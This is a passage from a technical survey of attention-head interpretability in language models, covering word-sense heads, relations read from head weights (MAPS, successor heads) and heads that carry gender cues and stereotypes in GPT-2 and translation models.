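They used 504 pairs of sentences for which people had rated how related the two uses of a noun were. For each pair, they calculated the distance between the model's two vectors for the noun. This distance explained 0.15 of the variation in the ratings ($R^2$) for the small model and 0.52 for the larger one, while the figure for agreement between people was 0.64.

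In the small model, two heads in the third of its six layers, 3-1 and 3-2, stood out. Their attention from the noun to the adjective increased at about the same time as $R^2$, mostly between steps 1,000 and 2,000. By the end of training, 76% of the noun's attention in 3-2 went to the adjective on average.

Since the adjective always came right before the noun, these could simply be previous-token heads. Both attended more to the adjectives than to previous words in general, but by the end of training only 3-2 still did. Rivière and Trott then separated the adjective and noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb". Head 3-2 now attended mainly to "of", while 3-1 still attended to "friendly". When the clue was a verb instead, as in "He swung the bat", neither head attended to it much. In the larger model, several heads still attended to the clue after all these changes.

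To test whether the heads matter, Rivière and Trott set the heads' query and key matrices to zero at each checkpoint. The words then no longer affect where a head attends, but its output-value part keeps working. This tests the attention pattern more directly than removing the whole head. In another version, they restored the query and key weights from the first step of training. They compared the results with those from making the same changes to other heads in the same layers.

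In the small model, zeroing the weights of the two candidate heads lowered $R^2$ by 0.03 more than zeroing those of the controls, and restoring the early weights lowered it by 0.05 more. These are large effects for a model with an $R^2$ of 0.15. Disabling 3-1 did more harm early in training and disabling 3-2 did more harm later, which resembles the change of leading head in pythia-1b's agreement circuit. In the larger model, disabling six candidates lowered $R^2$ by only 0.001 more than disabling the controls, averaged over layers, and made no difference in the best layer. Other heads may perform the same function there, since the larger model has 384 heads and the small model has 24.

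Rivière and Trott followed nine more training runs of the small model with different random seeds. The timing was much the same, but the head that attended most to the adjective was in layer 3 in about half the runs and layer 4 in the others.

These heads may have nothing to do with ambiguity. A head that links any noun to its adjective would behave the same way, and Clark and colleagues had found one in BERT that did this fairly well. Rivière and Trott suggest comparing "marinated lamb" with "marinated pork", because "pork" has only one sense. If the heads respond equally to both, they carry out a grammatical step that happens to help with meaning.

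### How the causal evidence compares

The evidence is strongest for concept induction heads. Feucht and colleagues selected them on one task, completing names among random tokens, and tested them on others, such as translation, so the effects can't come from picking heads that happened to do well on the test. Concept and token heads also serve as controls for each other. They aren't matched by layer, since concept heads tend to come earlier, but I doubt that this explains the patching results. I think the evidence supports the fourth claim on Huang's ladder, a specific causal contribution, for the heads as a group but not for most of them individually. We still don't know how these heads find the right word to copy.

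In the smallest Pythia, the evidence for the word-sense heads supports the third claim, since disabling them changes the model's representation of the noun. However, Rivière and Trott selected and tested these heads on the same sentences and used only two control heads, though the model has only four heads per layer. They also measured distances between internal vectors, so we don't know whether disabling the heads would change the model's predictions. The causal evidence is weakest in the larger model, where the attention patterns look most like general disambiguation.

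There is no causal evidence for semantic induction heads yet. The relation index combines a head's attention pattern with an estimate of its output, which is more informative than an attention map but still correlational. A direct test would be to remove the ten or so heads that stand out for objects and check whether the model gets worse at predictions that depend on objects but not at those that depend on subjects.

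## Reading a head's relations from its weights

Ren and colleagues ran a model on a thousand annotated paragraphs to look for heads that link related words, so they could find only behaviour that those paragraphs triggered. A head's weights are the same for every text, so researchers can multiply them out to estimate what the head would write for any word in the vocabulary without running the model on text.

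### From weights to a table of words

Suppose a head puts all its attention on token $s$, and the vector at that position is still the token's embedding, $e_s$. The head then writes $e_s W_{OV}$ to the residual stream. Multiplying this by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives the amount that the head directly adds to the logit of each token in the vocabulary. To do this for every token at once, we replace $e_s$ with the embedding matrix $E$, which has one row per token:

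$$M = E\, W_{OV}\, W_U.$$

The entry in row $s$ and column $t$ is how much the head raises the logit of $t$ when it attends to $s$. If the head divides its attention between two tokens, it adds a weighted mix of their rows to the logits. Elhage and colleagues derived this matrix for models with one layer of heads and no feed-forward blocks, where the head's input is the embedding itself. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries, so researchers usually check only selected rows.

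For a small example, take a residual stream with three coordinates. The first stands for France, the second for Egypt, and the third is positive for countries and negative for cities. France is (1, 0, 1), Paris is (1, 0, −1), Egypt is (0, 1, 1) and Cairo is (0, 1, −1). The model knows little about Chile (0, 0, 1) or Santiago (0, 0, −0.5). The head keeps the first two coordinates and reverses the third, which turns France into Paris. If the unembedding uses the same six vectors, three rows of $M$ are:

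| Head attends to | France | Egypt | Chile | Paris | Cairo | Santiago |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Egypt | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Chile | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

To score the head on a relation, we list pairs of words that express it and count how often the head strongly promotes the right answer:

$$\text{relation score} = \frac{\text{pairs whose answer is among the } k \text{ highest entries in its row}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

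With $k = 1$, the head gets France and Egypt right and Chile wrong, so it scores 67%. The same weights map Paris to France, so this head maps capitals to countries as well.

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, used a similar score to find heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "first" into "second". They passed the embeddings through the model's first feed-forward block before multiplying, because this block seems to finish embedding the token. They counted a head as a successor head if, for more than half of the words, it promoted the next item more than any other item in the sequence. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

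### Twenty relations in six models

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extended this approach to 20 relations and called their method MAPS. They applied it to every head in GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The relations fall into four categories:

- **Algorithmic**, such as copying a name or giving a word's first letter
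- **Knowledge**, such as country to capital or "tiger" to "animal"
- **Linguistic**, such as "big" to "bigger" or "Anna" to "she"
- **Translation**, from English to French or Spanish

For most relations, the answer had to be among the top 10 tokens, or the top 25 in Llama, whose vocabulary is larger and often has more tokens for the same word. A head counted as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%. Elhelo and Geva also looked for heads that suppress the related word, using the lowest entries in each row. They included the first feed-forward block for every model except Llama 3.1 70B, which gave better results without it.

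Random matrices almost never reach the 15% threshold. Elhelo and Geva generated random matrices with the same mean and spread as the real weights. None passed in five of the models. In GPT-2 xl, five passed, compared with 250 of the model's 1,200 real heads. However, a random matrix scrambles its input, so this test can't show how much of a head's score comes from plain copying. A head that copies "big" might also promote "bigger" because the model's vectors for the two words are similar. A matrix that leaves its input unchanged would be a useful second control.

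Elhelo and Geva then compared the scores with the heads' outputs when the model runs. They used prompts such as "This is a document about England", converted each head's output at the last word into logits, and counted how often the related word ranked near the top. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation with the score from the weights was 0.90 for antonyms, 0.84 for capitals and 0.79 for pronouns, but 0.45 for linking a worker to a workplace ("chef" to "kitchen") and 0.37 for a word's last letter. These correlations mostly reflect whether a few heads stand out. For capitals, only 19 of the model's 1,024 heads scored above zero.

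Both measurements use the unembedding matrix, so their agreement doesn't show that the heads affect the model's answers. Elhelo and Geva tested this by setting heads' outputs to zero at the last token of prompts such as "The capital of France is". They removed the highest-scoring heads for the relation, including many below the 15% threshold, and compared the result with removing equally many random heads:

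| Relation | Model | Heads removed | Accuracy, intact | Without relation heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | Pythia 12B | 75 | 97% | 0% | 95% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 89% | 22% | 91% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 118 | 84% | 29% | 85% |
| Adjective to comparative | Pythia 12B | 150 | 91% | 20% | 82% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 69 | 98% | 91% | 95% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 175 | 98% | 85% | 98% |
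| Noun to pronoun | Pythia 12B | 105 | 88% | 46% | 86% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 154 | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The result for capitals is strong in all three models, and removing those heads left accuracy on other relations almost unchanged. The comparative heads in Pythia 12B are less specific, since removing them also lowered accuracy on other relations from 92% to 63%. In both Llama models, removing the pronoun heads had no effect. Removing the Spanish heads from Llama 3.1 8B raised accuracy from 94% to 97%. Other components may compensate for the missing heads, or these models may compute the answer in another way.

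The random heads came from all layers, but most relation heads are in the middle and upper layers, so the comparison doesn't control for layer. I doubt this matters for capitals, where removing the relation heads did far more damage than removing random heads and left other tasks intact.

The blog post *Antonym Heads Predict Semantic Opposites in Language Models* tests whether the most important head can be identified from the weights. Its author scored every head in 13 models on 54 pairs of opposites, such as "hot" and "cold". The best head in Pythia-1b gave the right opposite a little over 60% of the time. The author then removed heads one at a time from the four models with the highest-scoring antonym heads. Removing the highest-scoring head did the most damage in only two of them. A high score from the weights is therefore a good reason to test a head, but another head may matter more.

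### One head, several relations

Many heads pass the test for more than one relation. Of the classified heads, 38% in GPT-2 xl, 29% in Phi-2, 20% in both Pythia models and 11% in both Llama models encode relations from more than one category. Elhelo and Geva conclude that smaller models generally encode more relations in a single head. They treat Llama 3.1 8B as an exception, perhaps because of its grouped-query attention.

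The evidence that size affects the share is weak, because the share did not change with size within either family. It is 11% in both Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, although the larger model has almost nine times as many parameters. The families also differ in vocabulary, training data and the value of $k$, any of which could affect the count.

Grouped-query attention seems to affect how relations are distributed across heads. In the Llama 3.1 models, heads that share keys and values often implement the same relation, or one promotes the related word while another suppresses it. This is probably because the shared values carry the same information from a token, but each head writes it with its own $W_O$. For example, a group that extracts a country's identity can contain one head that promotes the country's capital and another that suppresses it.

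A single name for a head hides this variety. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, instead split each head's matrices into separate directions with singular value decomposition. For the query-key matrix, this gives

$$W_{QK} = \sum_i \lambda_i\, q_i^{\top} k_i,$$

where each term adds to the attention score when the current token matches the direction $q_i$ and the earlier token matches $k_i$. The number $\lambda_i$ sets the strength of the term.

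In Llama 3.2 1B, one pair of directions in head 11-25 links words about festivals to words about months and holidays, so "pumpkin" attends to "Halloween". Setting that pair's $\lambda_i$ to zero weakened this attention. Another pair in the same head responds to places, including phrases like "from" followed by a location.

### Where head 1-5 looks, and why it avoids repeats

MAPS examines only the weights that determine what a head writes. A separate analysis of GPT-2 small's L1H5 (layer 1, head 5, counting from 0) examines the weights that determine which tokens the head attends to. L1H5 attends from "cat" to "dog" and "horse", and from "red" to "green" and "blue", but not from "cat" to another "cat". If the text contains no other word of the same category, it attends to the first token.

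The researchers shuffled words from several categories and measured how much attention each head put on *other* words in the same category. Head 1-5 was far better at this than any other head in the model. They then replaced each earlier component's output with its average. Removing the position embeddings or the first attention layer had almost no effect, so the head must rely on the words' own vectors, as processed by the first feed-forward block. If $\tilde E$ contains these processed vectors for the whole vocabulary, the head's attention scores before scaling are

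$$\tilde E\, W_{QK}\, \tilde E^{\top}.$$

This matrix reproduced the pattern without any text. For "red", the highest entries were other colours, and "red" itself scored low.

That is odd, because a head that looks for similar vectors should prefer an identical one. To explain it, the researchers split $W_{QK}$ into a symmetric part, $S = (W_{QK} + W_{QK}^{\top})/2$, and a remainder that always contributes zero when a vector is compared with itself. The symmetric part alone reproduced the behaviour. A word's score with itself is

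$$x S x^{\top} = \sum_i \lambda_i (x \cdot p_i)^2,$$

where the $p_i$ are the eigenvectors of $S$ and here the $\lambda_i$ are its eigenvalues. Squares can't be negative, so only negative eigenvalues can lower this score.

Suppose one coordinate marks the category and has an eigenvalue of 1, while a second distinguishes words within the category and has an eigenvalue of −1. Let "cat" be (2, 1), "dog" (2, −1) and "red" (−2, 1). Then "cat" scores 4 + 1 = 5 with "dog", 4 − 1 = 3 with itself, and −4 − 1 = −5 with "red", so the head gives a higher score to a different animal than to the same one. If the second eigenvalue were 1 instead, "cat" would score 5 with itself and 3 with "dog".

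The researchers made a similar change to the real matrix. As they shrank the negative eigenvalues and then made them positive, words scored higher with themselves, while words in the same category remained linked. This is good evidence that the negative eigenvalues produce the avoidance.

They also report that 33 of the 64 eigenvalues they computed are negative, but Elhage and colleagues point out that a random matrix should have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so this count means little by itself. The experiment changed only the calculated table of attention scores, so it doesn't show what the head outputs after attending to "dog" or whether GPT-2's predictions depend on it.

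### What the weights leave out

The matrix $M$ is calculated as if the head attends fully to the word in question, but in a real text the head may attend elsewhere. Head 8-11 in GPT-2 small can copy names, with a score of 0.88 calculated from its weights, but whether it does so depends largely on the context. It promoted the name only 23% of the time on the prompt "This is a document about" followed by a name, and 92% of the time after examples such as "John->John; Donna->Donna".

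Earlier layers also complicate this reading, because by the middle of the model the vector at "England" contains much more than the embedding. A head can also write signals that later components use, instead of writing directly to the output. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, the main limitation of vocabulary projection is its assumption that internal vectors share the output vocabulary's space. This limitation may explain why Elhelo and Geva found few relations in early layers. It could also cause the method to miss a head like pythia-1b's 13-7, whose number signal affects the verb through neurons in later layers.

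Multi-token words have no row in $M$. Elhelo and Geva built their lists from single-token words, then checked in three models whether the scores also predicted heads' outputs for multi-token source words. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the correlation was at most 0.05 lower than for single-token words, and in the rest it fell by no more than 0.13. This makes sense if earlier layers have already gathered the word's meaning at its last token. But the answers had to be single tokens, so the test gives little evidence about heads that promote multi-token words.

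A list of relations also misses any relation that nobody thought to include. Elhelo and Geva therefore identified the 30 tokens whose vectors each head enlarges most relative to their original length. They gave GPT-4o these tokens and the five words that the head promotes most for each, and asked it to describe any pattern. GPT-4o described one for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. One head maps "week" to "month" and "month" to "year", and another maps "Jedi" to "lightsaber".

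Human judges and GPT-4o agreed on whether a head had a pattern for 80% of the heads sampled. For about one head in six, GPT-4o described a pattern that the judges couldn't see. Cho and colleagues also warn that automatic explanations can look plausible even for random features.

A table of word pairs can't capture relations that depend on the sentence, such as the direct-object relation. "Mice" can be the object of "chase" in one sentence and the subject of another verb in the next. The linguistic relations in MAPS are therefore about vocabulary and word forms, not the dependency relations that Clark and colleagues looked for in BERT. Such a table also can't capture the relations that semantic induction heads follow, which are at best those that a particular text describes.

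A head's query-key weights could in principle reveal that it attends from nouns to verbs, but the calculation for head 1-5 doesn't apply directly to many newer models. These models, including Llama and Pythia, use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an amount that depends on its position. The score between the same two words then changes with the distance between them, so each head needs a separate table of scores for every distance.

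The head may also be the wrong unit to study. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) splits the weights of a four-layer language model into simple pieces that can extend across several heads. One pair of query and key pieces makes most heads in a layer attend to recent tokens, and removing the query piece greatly weakened that attention in all the heads that had it. The same query piece combines with another key piece to direct attention to punctuation and line breaks, at different distances in different heads. Another query piece mainly matters at verbs in phrases like "there is" and "it seems". Reading one head at a time would show only part of each behaviour.

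## Tracing gender cues through heads

Elhelo and Geva searched heads' weights for several relations, including the one from a noun to its pronoun, such as "Anna" to "she". A model needs this mapping to write correct English, but the same mapping produces a stereotype if the noun is "nurse". In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) contrast the prompts "The king laughed because" and "The salesperson laughed because". A model should strongly prefer "he" after the first, but a strong preference for either pronoun after the second is a bias, because nothing in the text indicates a gender.

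*GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) calls these factual gender and stereotypical gender. A head that moves gender information from a noun to the position where the model predicts a pronoun could carry either or both. Showing that a head carries gender information therefore doesn't show that it causes bias. Removing the head could weaken a stereotype, damage the model's grammar, or even strengthen the stereotype if the head was supplying evidence against it.

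### Sentences in which gender should not matter

To measure stereotypes, researchers need sentences in which a pronoun's gender doesn't affect the right answer. Two groups published sets of such sentences in 2018.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, introduced WinoBias, which has 3,160 sentences built from 40 occupations. Each sentence mentions two occupations and a pronoun that refers to one of them. In half the sentences, the pronoun matches that occupation's majority gender in US labour statistics (90% of nurses are women, for example), and in the other half it doesn't. The three coreference systems they tested scored an average of 21.1 F1 points higher on the matching sentences.

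Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, introduced Winogender, a set of 720 sentences that each mention a person by occupation and another participant. Two of them begin "The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger even though she". One ends with "knew it was too late" and the other with "was already dead". Changing "she" to "he" doesn't change who the pronoun refers to, and people agreed with the intended answer 94.9% of the time. But a rule-based coreference system changed its answer in 68% of the "she"/"he" pairs.

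Rudinger and colleagues point out that a system that passes such a test may still be biased in ways the sentences don't cover. Winogender also contains typographical errors and sentences that break its own template rules, as Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) found in *WinoPron*.

### Causal mediation analysis

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used these sentences to look for the parts of GPT-2 that transmit gender bias, with a method borrowed from medical statistics. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through aspirin, the mediator. In a language model, the treatment is a changed word, the outcome is the prediction, and the mediator can be an attention head. These effects are easier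 to test in a model than in a patient, because researchers can run the same sentence with and without the changed word.

The outcome is a ratio of two probabilities:

$$y = \frac{p(\text{anti-stereotypical continuation})}{p(\text{stereotypical continuation})}.$$

After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so $y$ is about 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, and $y$ is about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93.

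This number reflects both grammar and stereotype. A model with no stereotype about nurses would have a $y$ of 1 on the first prompt. If it responded to "man" as GPT-2 correctly does, its total effect would still be 12.1.

The WinoBias sentences avoid most of this problem. Vig and colleagues cut them off right after the pronoun, as in "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The stereotypical continuation is "was caring", where "she" refers to the nurse, and the anti-stereotypical one is "was screaming", where "she" refers to the farmer. The treatment changes "she" to "he". Both continuations are grammatical after either pronoun, so an unbiased model should have a total effect of zero.

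To separate the effects, write $y(u, z)$ for the ratio on sentence $u$ when one head has the attention weights $z$. Let $u$ be the sentence with "she", $u'$ the one with "he", and $z$ and $z'$ the weights that the head normally has on each. Averaged over all sentences, the effects are

$$\text{total} = \frac{y(u', z')}{y(u, z)} - 1, \qquad \text{direct} = \frac{y(u', z)}{y(u, z)} - 1, \qquad \text{indirect} = \frac{y(u, z')}{y(u, z)} - 1.$$

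The direct effect changes the pronoun but holds the head's attention fixed. The indirect effect leaves the pronoun alone and gives the head the attention it would have had with the other one. With made-up numbers for one head:

| Pronoun in the sentence | Head's attention taken from | $y$ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | she | 0.50 | |
| he | he | 0.80 | Total: 0.60 |
| he | she | 0.74 | Direct: 0.48 |
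| she | he | 0.56 | Indirect: 0.12 |

Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects in GPT-2 approximately add up to the total effect, although this need not hold in a nonlinear network.

### Ten heads in GPT-2

On WinoBias, GPT-2 small had a total effect of 0.25, compared with 0.07 for a copy with random weights, and the largest GPT-2 had an effect of 1.05. These figures exclude every sentence with a negative effect and the weakest quarter of the rest. For GPT-2 small, 87 of 160 sentences remained. Without this filter, GPT-2 small had an effect of 0.12.

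Vig and colleagues then changed the attention of heads in groups, building each group one head at a time by adding the head that raised the indirect effect most. Ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads were enough to match the effect of changing all of them. The first six came from layers 4 and 5, in the middle of the network. Across four sizes of GPT-2, 4% to 8% of the heads were enough, depending on the model and the set of sentences.

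Ten heads that raise the effect can match the total for all heads because many of the others lower it. Further heads may also raise it, so the effect is less concentrated than the match suggests.

The three heads with the largest effects attend from the pronoun to different places: head 5-10 to the person whom the stereotype suggests, 5-8 to the words after that person, and 4-6 to the other person. These heads look much like coreference heads, and an earlier visual inspection linked 5-10 to coreference. They may perform ordinary coreference that goes wrong when the model relies on a stereotype to decide whom "she" means.

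The pattern held in two other models that predict text from left to right, but less clearly in BERT and RoBERTa. In the large version of BERT, whether the effect was concentrated in a few heads or spread over many depended on how the researchers scored multi-word continuations.

GPT-2 is now a very small and old model, so this study matters mainly as a starting point. Later researchers kept its central method, patching, but found that the choice of input matters a great deal. In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) searched the same GPT-2 small with prompts such as "The nurse said that". Three search methods agreed on five of their top ten heads, but most of the heads were in the last four layers instead of the middle ones.

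The two studies gave the model different problems. In WinoBias, the pronoun is already in the text, and a head has to connect it to a person. After "The nurse said that", a head has to carry gender from "nurse" to the last word so the model can predict a pronoun. Chintam and colleagues took the replacement values from prompts such as "The man said that", so a head that only passed on factual gender could score well on this test. The search therefore finds heads that *can* carry gender to the last word, but it doesn't show whether they normally carry factual or stereotypical gender.

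They also fine-tuned only the selected heads, using text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. Fine-tuning the ten heads chosen by one method lowered GPT-2's preference for the more stereotyped sentence in CrowS-Pairs, another set of minimal pairs, from 58% to 55%. Fine-tuning ten random heads made no difference. On WinoBias, the score improved by 0.9% with the selected heads and by 1.9% with the random heads, but neither improvement was significant. Different kinds of gender bias may therefore depend on different heads.

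### Shared routes for grammar and stereotype

If factual and stereotypical gender used separate components, we could remove one and keep the other. Recent evidence suggests that they overlap heavily.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) studied texts with three candidate pronouns. For example, a text refers to a technician as "they" and then a customer as "she", before continuing "The technician said that". The correct pronoun is "they", the most recent one is "she", and the stereotypical one is "he". The researchers searched for directions in the residual stream that control each choice, using a version of the alignment search that Yao and colleagues had applied to head 13-7 in pythia-1b.

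Directions existed for the most recent pronoun, the correct pronoun and the stereotype, but the last two were hard to tell apart. In Qwen2.5-7B, the directions for the most recent pronoun produced the predicted answer 90% of the time on sentences that isolate recency, compared with 32% and 39% for the other two kinds. On sentences meant to isolate the stereotype, the directions for the correct pronoun scored 94%, higher than the stereotype directions (81%).

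Their analysis of attention heads gave similar results. A small set of heads retrieves the occupation and its pronoun as one unit, for both the correct pronoun and the stereotypical one. A different, larger set of heads copies the most recent pronoun as a word. Feucht and colleagues found a similar division between concept heads and token heads. It makes sense that the correct and stereotypical pronouns rely on the same heads, since both depend on finding "technician" and retrieving what the model associates with it.

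Veloso and Schütze compared whole circuits, including the feed-forward blocks, in Llama 3.1 8B and an OLMo model. They found one circuit for stereotyped prompts such as "The nurse identifies as" and another for factual prompts such as "She identifies as". In Llama, the stereotype circuit recovered all of the model's performance on the factual prompts. When they removed the neurons most relevant to stereotypes, the models also became much worse at factual gender. This damage did not show up on some bias benchmarks, because a model that can no longer distinguish gender at all can look less biased.

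Factual gender and stereotype may be partly separable. Limisiewicz and colleagues rated words for both, then measured how strongly each rating shifted Llama 2 13B's choice between "he" and "she". Erasing the stereotype from the feed-forward blocks lowered its influence from 0.244 to 0.098, but also lowered the influence of factual gender from 0.322 to 0.159. A version that protects the directions most closely tied to factual gender kept more of factual gender's influence (0.206), but also slightly more of the stereotype's (0.119).

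### Removing gender-cue heads from translation models

Translation makes a model's choice of gender visible. The English phrase "the housekeeper" doesn't specify gender, but Italian needs a masculine or feminine article, and usually a matching noun. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The cook prepared a soup for the housekeeper because he helped clean the room". In July 2026, ChatGPT translated "the housekeeper" as the feminine "la governante" whether the sentence had "he" or "she".

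Manna and colleagues used 1,582 minimal pairs of this kind, adapted from the translation benchmark WinoMT. They tested three models trained for translation: TowerInstruct, built on Llama 2 7B, and GemmaX2 and TowerPlus, both built on Gemma 2 9B. A model gets a pair right only if both translations have the correct gender. The team also replaced the pronoun with "they" to see which gender each model chooses without a cue.

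Training for translation made the models much better at using the pronoun. In Italian, the share of pairs they got right rose from 12.9% for Llama 2 to 33.3% for TowerInstruct, and from 10.2% for Gemma 2 to 43.2% for GemmaX2 and 64.3% for TowerPlus. But the masculine default did not always weaken. TowerPlus was the best of the five models at following "he" and "she", yet with "they" it chose the masculine form in Italian 89% of the time, compared with 86% for Gemma 2.

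To find the heads responsible, they measured how much each head attends to "he" or "she" while the model writes the article and noun for the occupation. They ranked the heads separately for masculine and feminine sentences. Heads generally attended more to "she" than to "he". The same group's earlier *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) describes two such heads in layer 15 of the Llama 2 family. Their attention to feminine cues had already risen in TowerBase, the stage between Llama 2 and TowerInstruct. But the masculine default weakened markedly only in TowerInstruct, so attending to the cue was evidently not enough to change the output.

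Manna and colleagues therefore set the outputs of up to 20 of the top heads at a time to zero and compared the effect with that of zeroing the same number of random heads. They measured the probabilities of the masculine and feminine articles (*il* or *lo* against *la* in Italian) at the point where the model writes the article, because that is where it selects a gender. The article's gender matched the noun's in at least 97% of the translations they could check. They left out German because the same article can be masculine in one grammatical case and feminine in another.

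The table shows how often a correct form flipped to the other gender. Removing more heads than the number listed made little further difference.

| Model | Language | Heads removed | Share of all heads | Feminine forms flipped | Masculine forms flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | Italian | 4 | 0.4% | 74.3% | 9.5% |
| | French | 5 | 0.5% | 79.1% | 4.3% |
| | Spanish | 6 | 0.6% | 74.7% | 6.2% |
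| GemmaX2 | Italian | 12 | 1.8% | 49.6% | 8.2% |
| | French | 17 | 2.5% | 51.9% | 8.1% |
| | Spanish | 17 | 2.5% | 51.1% | 5.0% |
| TowerPlus | Italian | 7 | 1.0% | 27.2% | 0.6% |
| | French | 16 | 2.4% | 27.8% | 1.4% |
| | Spanish | 15 | 2.2% | 19.2% | 0.6% |

Removing even 20 random heads barely changed the probabilities. TowerPlus lost its feminine forms more gradually than the other models, so it may spread gender information over more heads. Removing several heads together may explain why the effect is stronger here than in the EuroLLM study, which found neither of its two cue heads crucial.

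### Correcting a masculine default

Manna and colleagues interpret these heads as a correction mechanism. The models treat a person as male by default, and these heads supply the contextual evidence that overrides the default. Removing them makes the output more biased, so finding and deleting "gender heads" would be the wrong way to make a translator fairer.

The flips also follow stereotypes, most clearly in GemmaX2. In Italian, removing the heads flipped 31% of feminine forms for female-dominated occupations and 70% for male-dominated ones. Masculine forms almost never flipped for male-dominated occupations, but 16% did for female-dominated ones. Without these heads, GemmaX2 relies on occupational stereotypes as well as the masculine default.

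The lopsided flips don't necessarily mean that the heads carry mainly feminine information. Suppose the default adds 2 to the log-odds of the masculine form, and the heads shift the log-odds equally for both genders, adding 4 for "he" and subtracting 4 for "she". The log-odds are then 6 with "he" and −2 with "she", and the model gets both right. Removing the heads leaves 2 in both cases, a masculine probability of 88%. The prediction for "she" flips to masculine, while the masculine probability for "he" only drops from 99.8% to 88%.

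The results for "they" offer a rough check on whether removing the heads erased the cue completely. If it did, TowerInstruct should choose masculine forms 73% to 78% of the time in these three languages, as it does with "they". Its feminine forms flipped to masculine at about that rate, but at most 9.5% of its masculine forms became feminine, when roughly a quarter should have. Information from "he" may therefore also travel by another route, which Manna and colleagues say they can't rule out. The comparison is loose, because the rates for "they" come from all the sentences and the flips only from those the model had translated correctly. Reporting log-odds as well as probabilities would help settle the question.

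The warning about deletion also applies outside attention heads. Limisiewicz and colleagues erased stereotypes from the feed-forward blocks of ALMA-R, another translation model based on Llama 2. In Czech, the accuracy gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences narrowed from 26.3 to 21.6 points, but the gap between men and women widened from 2.1 to 17.7. When they also protected factual gender, the gap between men and women widened only to 7.2 points.

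The evidence from Manna and colleagues clearly supports the third claim on Huang's ladder, that intervening on the heads changes the output. It partly supports the fourth, that the heads make a specific causal contribution, because intervening on random heads had so little effect. But they don't report matching the random heads by layer, and they tested no task besides gender. The intact masculine forms are weak evidence of specificity, since a model that ignored the context would also get most of them right. If the same heads also carry information about whether the housekeeper is singular or plural, they carry context in general rather than gender specifically.

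Other limits come from the choice of heads and sentences. Ranking heads by direct attention to the pronoun misses any head that reads gender from a position where an earlier head copied it. The experiment also used only pairs that the model translated correctly and for which the intact model preferred the right article. For TowerInstruct in Italian, that left 358 of the 1,582 pairs, so the results show what supports its correct translations but give little insight into why it usually fails. The sentences cover only binary gender, and Italian, French and Spanish are closely related and mark it in much the same way.

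## Scoring heads for stereotypes and pruning them

The cue heads in translation models helped to override a masculine default, so removing them made the output more biased. Other researchers look for heads that increase bias. They score a whole model's bias, estimate how much each head raises or lowers that score, and remove the heads that raise it most. Whether a head counts as a "bias head" depends on the measure used, and scores on several common measures also improve when a model gets worse at language.

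### From a bias measure to a score per head

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bias A-head?*, used the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which adapts a psychological test of implicit associations to language models. It needs four lists of words. In the gender version, $X$ contains words that stereotypes link to women, such as "emotional", and $Y$ contains words that they link to men. $A$ and $B$ contain plainly feminine and masculine words, such as "she" and "he". The association of a word $w$ with the feminine list is

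$$s(w) = \text{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b),$$

where the cosine is 1 if two words' vectors in the model's last layer point the same way. SEAT compares the two lists of stereotyped words:

$$|\text{SEAT}| = \frac{\left|\,\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y)\,\right|}{\text{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w)}.$$

Suppose two words in $X$ have associations of 0.3 and 0.2, and two words in $Y$ have −0.1 and −0.2. The averages differ by 0.40 and the standard deviation of all four associations is 0.24, so the score is about 1.7. If all four were a tenth as large, the score would still be 1.7, because SEAT measures how cleanly the lists separate, not how strong the associations are.

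To divide this score among heads, Yang and colleagues reused Michel and colleagues' pruning mask, with SEAT in place of the model's loss. If $m_h$ is the mask that multiplies a head's output, the head's bias score is the slope

$$b_h = \frac{\partial\, |\text{SEAT}|}{\partial m_h}.$$

Michel and colleagues took an absolute value for each head, but here the sign matters. If $b_h$ is 0.05, removing the head should lower SEAT by about 0.05, assuming the effect is linear. If $b_h$ is negative, removing the head should raise SEAT. Yang and colleagues call every head with a positive score a biased head.

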